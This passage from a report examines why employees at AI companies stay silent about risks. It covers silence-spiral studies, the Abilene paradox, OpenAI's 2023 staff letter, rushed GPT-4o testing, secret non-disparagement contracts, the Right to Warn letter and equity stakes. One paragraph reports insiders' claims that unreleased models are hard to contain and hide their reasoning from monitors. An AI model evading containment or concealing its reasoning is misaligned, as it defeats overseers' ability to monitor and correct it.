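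Fear of isolation also did not have the effect Noelle-Neumann expected. Employees who feared it more were slightly more willing to talk to coworkers, and no less willing to talk to management. Petrič and Orehek suggest that universities value independence, so staff may object to social pressure when they notice it. The survey questions may also explain the result. One was whether colleagues would condemn the respondent for telling superiors that somebody had lost a USB key with sensitive data. This measures expected anger at reporting a colleague rather than expected isolation for voicing an unpopular opinion.

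Employees who knew more about security were slightly more willing to talk to coworkers, but not to management. Older staff were more willing to speak to managers, and longer-serving staff were more willing to speak to coworkers. All the factors together explained 18 percent of the variation in willingness to talk to coworkers and 13 percent for management, so the model did not include most of what makes an employee speak. Only 7.6 percent of staff gave complete answers, and people who finish a survey about information security are probably more willing than most to discuss it.

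In Ljubljana the cautious employees were on management's side, but at an AI company they could be on either side. A researcher who wants tighter protection for the company's models may be repeating official policy, while one who wants to delay a profitable release is opposing it. If the Ljubljana pattern holds, the first researcher will speak more readily, and her colleagues' silence will matter to her mainly when she thinks they disagree. The study provides little evidence about the second, because it did not find that critics of security spoke more when they felt supported.

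Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *A spiral of voice?*, studied what employees wrote on an internal forum at Jyske Bank in Denmark. The bank had about 4,000 employees, and any of them could start a discussion under their own name and photograph. Over four months, Madsen and Johansen collected 72 posts, with 522 comments and 3,443 likes, and interviewed 24 employees. Forty-two of the posts grew into discussions. A typical discussion began with a complaint about the telephone system or a faulty credit card. Colleagues added likes and comments, and the responsible manager, aware that the whole bank was watching, replied after one to three days. Madsen and Johansen call this pattern a spiral of voice.

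Employees described the danger of going first much as the threshold model would predict. One asked two people before posting, but wondered whether they were the only ones who agreed. She said "it is easier to walk in a flock when the flock has already formed". Even giving a controversial post its first like was hard, because it felt like signing the post. Writers improved their chances by linking a complaint to the bank's own slogans or reputation, while managers tended to ignore angry outbursts. An AI employee could do something similar by quoting the company's published safety commitments.

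The bank had encouraged open discussion since 2003, so its staff had good reason to expect an answer. The posts also can't show how many people decided not to write. A broken credit card is a much safer subject than an executive's judgement. The study is good evidence that visible support can encourage more support where speaking is already fairly safe, but it offers only limited evidence about companies where employees expect punishment.

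In *Motives for employee silence in an organization* (Kunasz, 2022), a survey of 426 people in north-western Poland, about 24 percent agreed that they keep silent at work because others say nothing too, and about 60 percent disagreed. Those who agreed also tended to report keeping silent out of fear, which fits the spiral of silence, but some may have concluded that the matter was unimportant or that someone else would raise it.

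### Objections to the theory and replies

A correlation of 0.10 may be too small to silence a workforce unless the effect builds up as each person's silence influences the next. In the worked example, silence builds up when people respond strongly to what they hear, but grows little after the first round when they respond weakly. The case for a spiral in companies therefore rests on the stronger effects found among people who know each other, and on the possibility that colleagues show similar effects.

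Most of the studies also use hypothetical questions. A respondent who says she would join a discussion has not had to do it in front of her manager. People may overstate their willingness to speak, or may think of a risk while answering the survey that they would forget in a lively conversation. The Danish posts are real, but researchers can rarely observe silence without asking about it. The best approach would be to compare what employees say privately with what they say in meetings on the same subject.

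Timing is a more basic problem, because a spiral is a change over time and most surveys take place once. Bodor's 2012 review of 32 studies concluded that 28 had paid no attention to timing. A single survey also can't establish whether believing that others agree makes people speak. Talkative people may discover that colleagues agree with them, and people who are sure of their views may both speak more and assume that others share them. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, partly addressed these problems by surveying the same people three times about unemployment. He estimated how changes in the climate of opinion related to changes in willingness to speak, and his findings supported the theory's account of change. The Ljubljana survey took place only once, so it tested who would speak but not whether silence grew.

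People who fall silent when outnumbered may not fear isolation. An engineer who thinks that nine of ten colleagues favour a release may stay silent because she sees no chance of stopping it. Learning that many colleagues share her view could encourage her to speak, whether she had feared isolation or thought that objecting was futile.

The workplace studies took place at a university, at a bank and among employees of many kinds in Poland, but none took place at a frontier developer. What AI employees said in 2026 fits the theory in some ways. Many of them warned publicly about AI in general, and they had good reason to think colleagues shared their worry, since researchers had long compared estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. The theory would predict more silence about a particular release, where an employee is less sure of support. It would also predict that some people who signed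 the July statement would not have signed first. Testing that second prediction would require not only the list of names but also the date of each signature and some record of what later signatories believed their colleagues' views were before they saw the earlier names.

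## The Abilene paradox and false agreement in decisions to train and release models

In the Abilene paradox, a group makes a decision that most of its members privately oppose because they misread one another's opinions. At an AI company, the group might decide to start training a larger model, or to release one that most people in the meeting would rather hold back.

### Harvey's family outing

In *The Abilene Paradox*, Harvey (1974) named the paradox after a trip he took with his wife and her parents. They were playing dominoes in Coleman, Texas, in 104-degree heat when his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. His wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey thought it was a terrible one, but he agreed and said he hoped her mother wanted to go. Her mother said that of course she did. They drove through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning, ate badly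 and came home four hours later. After they got back, his mother-in-law said she would rather have stayed at home. It turned out that nobody had wanted to go, including his father-in-law, who had suggested it in case his visitors were bored.

Harvey, who taught management, saw the same sequence in organizations. Members privately agree about their problem and what to do about it, but they tell each other the opposite, so each is wrong about what the others think. They then make a decision that contradicts what they want. When it turns out badly, they blame each other or the boss, and if they never discover that they had agreed, they are likely to do it again.

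His business example is Ozyx, a small industrial company that was spending heavily on a research project. A consultant talked separately to the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager. Each thought the project would fail and could ruin the company, but none had told the others. The president was worried about bad press and about the vice-president's ulcer. The vice-president expected to lose his job if he questioned the project. The research manager wrote vague progress reports with a positive slant because his superiors seemed so committed. At their next budget meeting, they praised the project and voted unanimously to continue it. They faced the truth about eight months later, but the company still missed a payroll and spent two years cutting back.

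In the same way, a safety team could soften a test summary because executives seem set on a launch date. The executives would then not see evidence that might have persuaded them to move the date.

Harvey traced this behaviour to a fear of separation from the group, much as Noelle-Neumann traced silence to a fear of isolation. He accepted that the danger could be real, since people do lose jobs for objecting. But he thought people overlooked the danger of going along, because if everyone expects a project to fail, some of them will probably lose their jobs anyway. His remedy was for one person, of any rank, to call the key people together, admit to doubts and ask where the others stood. If the others share the doubts, the group can resolve the problem in minutes. If they don't, the person has started a real argument and may suffer for it.

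Harvey had little evidence for the paradox, and in an epilogue to a later reprint he admitted that he could not prove scientifically that it occurs. His in-laws might have wanted to go to Abilene and changed their story after a bad meal. His other main example, the Watergate burglary, has the same weakness. Jeb Magruder, who helped approve the bugging plan, told investigators that nobody had been very keen on it, but by then he had a strong incentive to say so. People who leave an AI company after a release goes wrong may also remember more doubt than they had at the time.

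### Groupthink and races between companies

The psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for a different failure. In the usual account, members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop looking for faults in a plan and come to believe in it. In a secret ballot, they would vote for the plan, whereas the Ozyx managers would have voted against theirs. Real cases can be harder to classify, because Janis also described members who suppressed their doubts, and Harvey thought that many of Janis's examples were cases of the Abilene paradox.

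Suppose four managers at an AI company are about to release a model on Friday, and any one of them could stop it by objecting. Each privately prefers to wait a month, which is worth 10 points to her, but she expects to lose 4 points of goodwill for every colleague whose wishes she frustrates. If she thinks the other three want to release on Friday, she expects to lose 12 points by objecting, so she keeps quiet. Once one colleague admits to doubts, the expected loss falls to 8 points and she objects too. Whoever speaks first has to risk losing 12 points, although she would actually lose nothing because all four prefer to wait.

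Two companies may race to release models even when everyone in both knows that everyone would prefer a joint delay. Suppose that each company gets 3 points if both wait and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To delay together, the companies need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

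The result changes if executives fear their own model so much that releasing it while the other company waits is worth only 2 points. Each company would then rather wait if the other does too. Both could still release because neither is sure what the other will do, and an honest exchange of views could help. This case lies between the Abilene paradox and a prisoner's dilemma, and some AI employees seem to hope it is the one they face when they call for coordination.

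| Situation | What members privately want | What they believe | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene paradox | To stop | Their colleagues want to go ahead | Learning that colleagues also want to stop |
| Groupthink | To go ahead | Their colleagues agree, which is true | New evidence or a critic from outside |
| Race | To stop if rivals do | Rivals will go ahead | A commitment that rivals will keep |
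| Open disagreement | Some to stop, others to go ahead | Their colleagues are divided, which is true | Persuasion, or a ruling from whoever is in charge |

### Directors who underestimated each other's doubts

The strongest field evidence of false agreement in firms concerns company boards. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who sit on a board without working for the company. The sample covered more than 200 medium-sized public companies in the United States, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how much the other directors shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns in board meetings, and the board was then less likely to change the strategy.

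Westphal and Bednar had data on what individual directors thought, whereas Harvey relied on stories that people told after a failure. Their study also links the misjudgement to something the company did, although, as with any survey, the link could partly have other causes. The directors they surveyed were judging a strategy that had visibly disappointed. Directors of an AI company with fast-growing sales have no such signal, and a worrying test result may never reach them.

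Directors misjudged each other less when more of them were friends and when they were alike in gender, education and professional background. Friends may guess each other's doubts more accurately and still hesitate to voice them, so this finding and Edmondson's warning about cohesive teams could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the result carries over to AI companies, people would be more likely to misread each other in a launch meeting of near-strangers from research, sales and policy than in a research team whose members have worked together for years.

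The Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the study with the board of a small public health group in Denver. One member argued that the group should hand out clean needles to drug users, which was illegal there. The other eight were uneasy but sat through months of meetings about how to do it. When the vice-president, Mary Seawell, finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. The case differs slightly from the Abilene paradox because one person did want the plan, and his confidence made it look popular. It also ended worse than Harvey's theory would suggest, because the quarrel between that member and the others started the decline that ended the group.

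### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. An early version had more than 500 signatures. That evening, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) put the number at more than 700 of 770 employees, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put it at over 737, or about 96 percent. The threat worked because Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who left and OpenAI could not sustain the loss of so many people, as Hetzner (2023) explains in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*.

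Agreement this complete is unusual in a company whose staff had been divided, as The Information reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*. Some of it may have been false. Weeks later, Business Insider interviewed current and former employees. According to Sohail's summary of those interviews in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, some had felt pressure to sign. One thought that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake because a share sale was pending.

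Two of the people who signed the letter had worked against Altman. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the first to sign was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had herself taken complaints about Altman's management to the board. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman that he was fired, also signed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati later testified that one reason she distrusted Altman was that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. An employee who knew none of this and saw her name at the top of the letter could easily have taken her for a firm supporter.

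Late signatures are weaker evidence of what people believed than early ones, because early signers took a risk and late signers could see that most of their colleagues had already signed. By the last count only about 33 people had not signed, and few employees would want to be among them if Altman came back.

The letter would fit the Abilene paradox only if most signatories had privately wanted Altman to stay away, and none of this shows that they did. Even the employee who doubted him wanted him back, for the money. Most people may simply have meant what they signed. The board had told them almost nothing. One employee said on the Monday that there had been no further explanation, according to AIPressRoom. A company memo quoted by Fortune (2023) told staff that the dismissal was not related to malfeasance or safety practices. In their letter, staff complained that the board had not provided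 evidence for its allegations, as PYMNTS reports. An employee could think that Altman had faults and still conclude that directors who would risk the whole company without explaining why were worse. On this reading, staff knew each other's opinions well enough but lacked information that Murati and the board had.

The threat to join Microsoft fits Harvey's story better than the demand for Altman's return does. In DailyAI's account of the interviews, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. If the board had refused to give way, hundreds of people might have felt bound to follow one another into a company that few of them liked. But they seem to have known that their colleagues were reluctant too, and many might have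 gone to other AI companies instead.

### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to go through its new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. A Washington Post investigation that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

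The Ozyx managers hid their doubts from each other, but people at OpenAI complained about the schedule while there was still time to change it. A member of the testing team also told the leadership in April that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs in the weeks before and warned the internal safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. The leaders kept to the date even though they knew about the problem.

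The case looks most like open disagreement that the leadership settled in favour of the launch. Many employees were dismayed that the company treated the tests as an afterthought, but they expected the model to pass, so they objected more to the process than to the release. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, and the member of the testing team said that a week had been enough. He also said that the team had decided afterwards not to do it that way again, and the company promised more time for testing in future.

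Some executives may have privately wanted a later date and assumed that the others would never accept one. Nothing in the account suggests this, but it can't be ruled out because nobody asked the executives separately, as the consultant did at Ozyx. The people who spoke to the Post were silent in a different way. They or their colleagues had complained inside the company, but they would not make the same complaint publicly under their own names.

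### Doubts about unreleased models in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, is about whether to release a model at all. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The models are hard to contain in tests, and some hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

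People who debate whether to train new models at all share their doubts with one another, at least within their own circles. The report describes real disagreement about how bad the problem is and what to do about it. It gives less information about how many people hold each view. Its two dozen sources are a small fraction of the people at the two companies, some of those sources may work elsewhere, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. An employee who reads that "many" colleagues share her doubts still can't tell whether that means a tenth or most of them.

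The sharpest division in the report is between staff and executives. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Yet some executives have publicly expressed similar concerns. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), President Trump dismissed it as a hoax that would weaken the United States against China.

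This has at least three possible explanations. First, staff may be misjudging their executives, who are as worried as they are. That would be close to what Harvey called phony conflict, in which people who agree blame each other for a decision that none of them likes. Second, the executives may be sincere but feel unable to stop alone. Such a race would explain why they ask for industry-wide limits while both companies keep building more powerful models. Altman and Amodei also warn that China could overtake the United States if it holds back. Third, executives may weigh the risks differently from their researchers, and their public statements may have few consequences for them.

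The companies' unilateral actions are a better guide than what they call for. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. It added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is a fair objection to employees who would accept internal use as a compromise. If these delays were substantial, the companies are freer to wait than they would be in a strict race. But the delays may have been too short to give a rival much advantage.

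Asking everyone involved in a release two anonymous questions would help to tell these explanations apart. The first is whether they would delay the release if rivals did not delay theirs, and the second is whether they would delay it if rivals did. If most people answered yes to the first but guessed that most of their colleagues would answer no, the company would be showing the false agreement of the Abilene paradox. If most answered yes only to the second, the company would be in a race with its rivals, which better communication among colleagues would not resolve.

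## Non-disparagement contracts at OpenAI and the Right to Warn letter

People who have left an AI company may be more willing than current staff to criticise it, because they no longer depend on its managers for promotion. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit paperwork to prevent this. It asked departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise a company. Shen (2024) writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that such clauses have been standard in separation agreements for years. OpenAI's version was harsher because employees could lose pay they had already earned if they refused to sign, and could not tell anyone the clause existed if they signed.

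### What leavers had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the main terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The agreement banned departing employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares or share-like units they had already earned. Piper put the likely value of this equity in the millions of dollars.

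*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, dates OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements to at least 2017. According to the post, they also banned any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Under that wording, a former employee could arguably break the agreement by helping a journalist, even if she never criticised OpenAI herself.

Five days after her first report, Piper published a second in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The documents that set up OpenAI's equity scheme gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases the exit documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity. A California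 employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people gave in. When one man turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed the threat and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while still making that equity depend on a signature.

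In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers departing employees a few weeks' or months' extra pay for promising not to criticise it, and those who refuse lose only that extra pay. At OpenAI, departing employees who refused risked losing equity that had already vested.

### Why the ban on mentioning the agreement mattered most

Suppose that 20 people leave a company in a year and none of them criticises it. A colleague who has never heard of the non-disparagement agreement at first thinks it equally likely that all 20 were content or that ten were worried, each with a 30 percent chance of speaking publicly if free to do so. If ten were worried and free to speak, the chance that all ten would stay quiet is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. The colleague should therefore be about 97 percent sure that everyone was content.

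However, if all 20 have signed a lifelong ban on criticism and obey it, they will be silent whether or not they were worried. A colleague who knows this learns nothing from their silence and should keep her estimate at 50 percent. The ban on criticism keeps the ten worried people quiet, but a colleague would mistake their silence for contentment only because they are also banned from mentioning the agreement. If she is worried herself, she may conclude that she is unusual, which is how pluralistic ignorance begins.

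The secrecy also isolated departing employees from one another. Those who had signed could not discuss the agreement, so someone with seven days to decide could not easily find out whether earlier employees had signed or what had happened to anyone who refused.

Former employees' silence sometimes made outsiders suspicious. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned in May 2024, people wondered whether the company had forced them out or was working on something dangerous. Piper attributes the speculation to the silence of former employees. Leike explained within days that he was worried about the company's attitude to safety, but rumours had already spread. A secret ban on criticism can thus lead outsiders to worry too much or too little about a departure.

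The "canaries" in the title of the LessWrong post are a way around such secrecy. A person publishes a statement that she has not signed any agreement that she is forbidden to mention, and takes it down if she ever signs one. Readers can then infer from its absence that she has signed one. This could not help people who had signed before posting a statement.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

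Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Piper reports that he publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money to leave without signing the non-disparagement agreement. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the agreement.

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman posted an apology. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

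The documents in Vox make the first part of that account hard to accept in full. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that let the company cancel vested equity, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the condition. They may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

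OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, which would mean that Kokotajlo kept his. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, but did not promise to treat critics equally.

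Within two weeks of OpenAI's promise on 23 May, five former employees signed a public letter about the risks of AI by name, and two others signed it anonymously. The anonymous signatures suggest that the contract was not the only thing keeping worried leavers quiet. The two may have distrusted the company's promise or feared for their careers, though they may also have still been bound by mutual clauses.

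### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Of the five who still worked at either company, the four at OpenAI were all anonymous, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used his name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

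The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws are little help, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

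- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- They would support a culture of open criticism in which staff can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
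- They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI signatories, said that the non-disclosure agreements and the dismissal of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner had led to these principles, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

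In their demand about retaliation, the signatories claimed the right to go straight to the public only while no adequate anonymous process for raising concerns exists. They accepted that once one exists, staff should use it first, and that staff should never release more confidential information than necessary. A company could therefore have greatly reduced the risk of leaks by building that process.

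When senators took up these criticisms that summer, Altman said OpenAI wanted current and former staff to feel free to raise concerns, and noted that it had already cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May (Press Herald, 2024). His response addressed the demand about criticism better than the others.

### Confidentiality is different from a ban on criticism

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since a rival could copy a training method and a thief could use details of how a company guards its models. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company will become impossible to manage. The Right to Warn signatories agreed that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

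OpenAI can protect its secrets without banning criticism. A former researcher who reveals how it trains its models breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if she praises the company and so complies with a non-disparagement clause. The non-disparagement clause would forbid her to say that she no longer trusts OpenAI's leaders with powerful AI, though saying so reveals no secret.

A non-disparagement agreement is a reasonable way to end a dispute over a bonus, but it is much harder to defend when it stops an employee from talking about a dangerous model. In a dispute with an employee, a company may be unable to answer her accusations publicly without inviting a lawsuit, and both sides may prefer a deal in which she receives extra money and each stays quiet about the other. When the subject is a dangerous model, however, the people who might be harmed have no part in the deal and receive nothing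 from it. The benefits of such a deal also don't justify threatening equity that someone has already earned or hiding the agreement.

Confidentiality alone can weaken a warning, because critics are more convincing when they give details, and the details are often secret. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. In the news report that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Perhaps the signatories were protecting secrets, or perhaps they had no worse incident to report and were worried mainly about the future. Outsiders could not tell which, and confidentiality could leave them just as unsure about a company that bans no criticism.

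### The complaint to the securities regulator

The exit agreement mainly kept former staff from speaking to the public. Whistleblowers then alleged that OpenAI's contracts also obstructed reports to the government. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, about their recent formal complaint. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators.

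Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements confidential, even where the terms were illegal, and give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The whistleblowers wanted fines even for violations that OpenAI had since corrected.

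The alleged consent rule would be a serious obstacle even if OpenAI never refused a request, because an employee would have to identify herself to the company before she could report it. Senator Chuck Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect, meaning that people speak less because they have seen others punished or cannot tell what is allowed. Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised contracts and for how many times employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. A low number would have been hard to interpret, since people deterred by the rule would not have asked.

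OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The company had not yet given Grassley's staff the contracts they requested in July. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency was investigating.

### What became of the four principles by December 2026

The campaign against bans on criticism has had the clearest results. Besides releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI pledged to senators in July 2024 that it would not enforce such agreements, with some exceptions, NDTV reported. Anthropic also changed its contracts. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said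 this conflicted with the company's mission and it had been removing the terms since 1 June.

McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, so its departing employees had much less to lose by refusing than OpenAI's did. But at least some of Anthropic's agreements were similarly secret. McCandlish first said that some had been unclear about whether people could mention them. When a reader objected that agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden it, McCandlish replied that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements. He said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, though the company would still honour mutual agreements.

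Google DeepMind kept its clause much longer. Its contracts forbid staff to criticise the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a Washington Post report of November 2026. Google has begun dropping the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also describes easier terms for new hires. The longest-serving staff, who probably know most, therefore remain formally bound.

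Google says it does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left, and the clause may not be enforceable. But a researcher who wants to publish a warning would have to trust a spokesperson's statement over a contract she signed. One employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

DeepMind staff can discuss the clause with one another. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which also draws on the Post, reports that dozens of them did so in a dedicated group, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Employees have also petitioned their managers to remove the clause. People leaving OpenAI could not do this while their agreement was secret. The DeepMind clause may keep warnings from the public, but it is less likely than OpenAI's agreement to make worried employees think they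 are alone.

Meta has shown that a company may still use an old contract against a critic. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, it used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the bar remained in force. She had not worked on frontier models, but Meta's AI researchers could reasonably see her case as a warning. Nobody can be sure how many other developers use such clauses, because a clause as secret as OpenAI's would be hard to detect.

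Progress on anonymous reporting has been slower. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), OpenAI had a phone line for employees' concerns, which members of Congress asked about in August 2024. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and Anthropic was preparing to publish one in late 2025. Transformer found OpenAI's policy short on specific protections and noted that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company. A company phone line falls well short of what the signatories had requested, which was a process whose anonymity staff could verify and that would also send reports to an independent organization. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish policies.

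Open criticism has become more common, though it is hard to credit the letter for this. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. On the July 2026 statement about the pace of AI, 24 percent of signatories were anonymous, compared with 46 percent on the Right to Warn letter. But the July statement was also safer to sign by name.

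The commitment not to retaliate over confidential information remains the most doubtful. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. According to Koch, one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating a security incident. All three say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

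By their account, they had been talking to outside experts as part of their work and had not gone public with secrets after other routes failed, so they did not need the protection the letter asked for. If OpenAI's account is right, the case is about ordinary confidentiality rules. Either way, a colleague with a worrying test result now has to guess which conversations with an evaluator the company will treat as part of her job.

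## Financial stakes as a reason for silence

An employee of an AI developer who misjudges what she may tell an outsider can lose her job and, with it, her unvested equity. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to take away former employees' vested equity, but staff still forfeit unvested equity when they leave, whatever their contracts say about criticism. For many of them, that unvested equity is now worth millions of dollars.

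### How AI staff are paid in shares

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in equity, including stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (which turn into shares once the employee has worked long enough). Both normally vest in steps. New employees at Anthropic wait six months before anything vests, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Suppose a researcher receives 4,800 units and earns 100 for each month of work, with the first 600 arriving together after six months. She gets nothing if she leaves after five months, 600 units if she leaves after six, and 2,400 if she leaves after two years.

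Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff depend mostly on tender offers, for which the company can choose the date, the price and who may take part, so OpenAI could threaten to exclude a departing employee. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) lists OpenAI share sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion by August 2026, the last at a valuation of $852 billion. Outside investors such as SoftBank bought the shares in earlier sales, but in 2026 OpenAI bought them itself, from both current and former employees. Former staff could therefore still sell, though it is unclear whether the company's public critics did.

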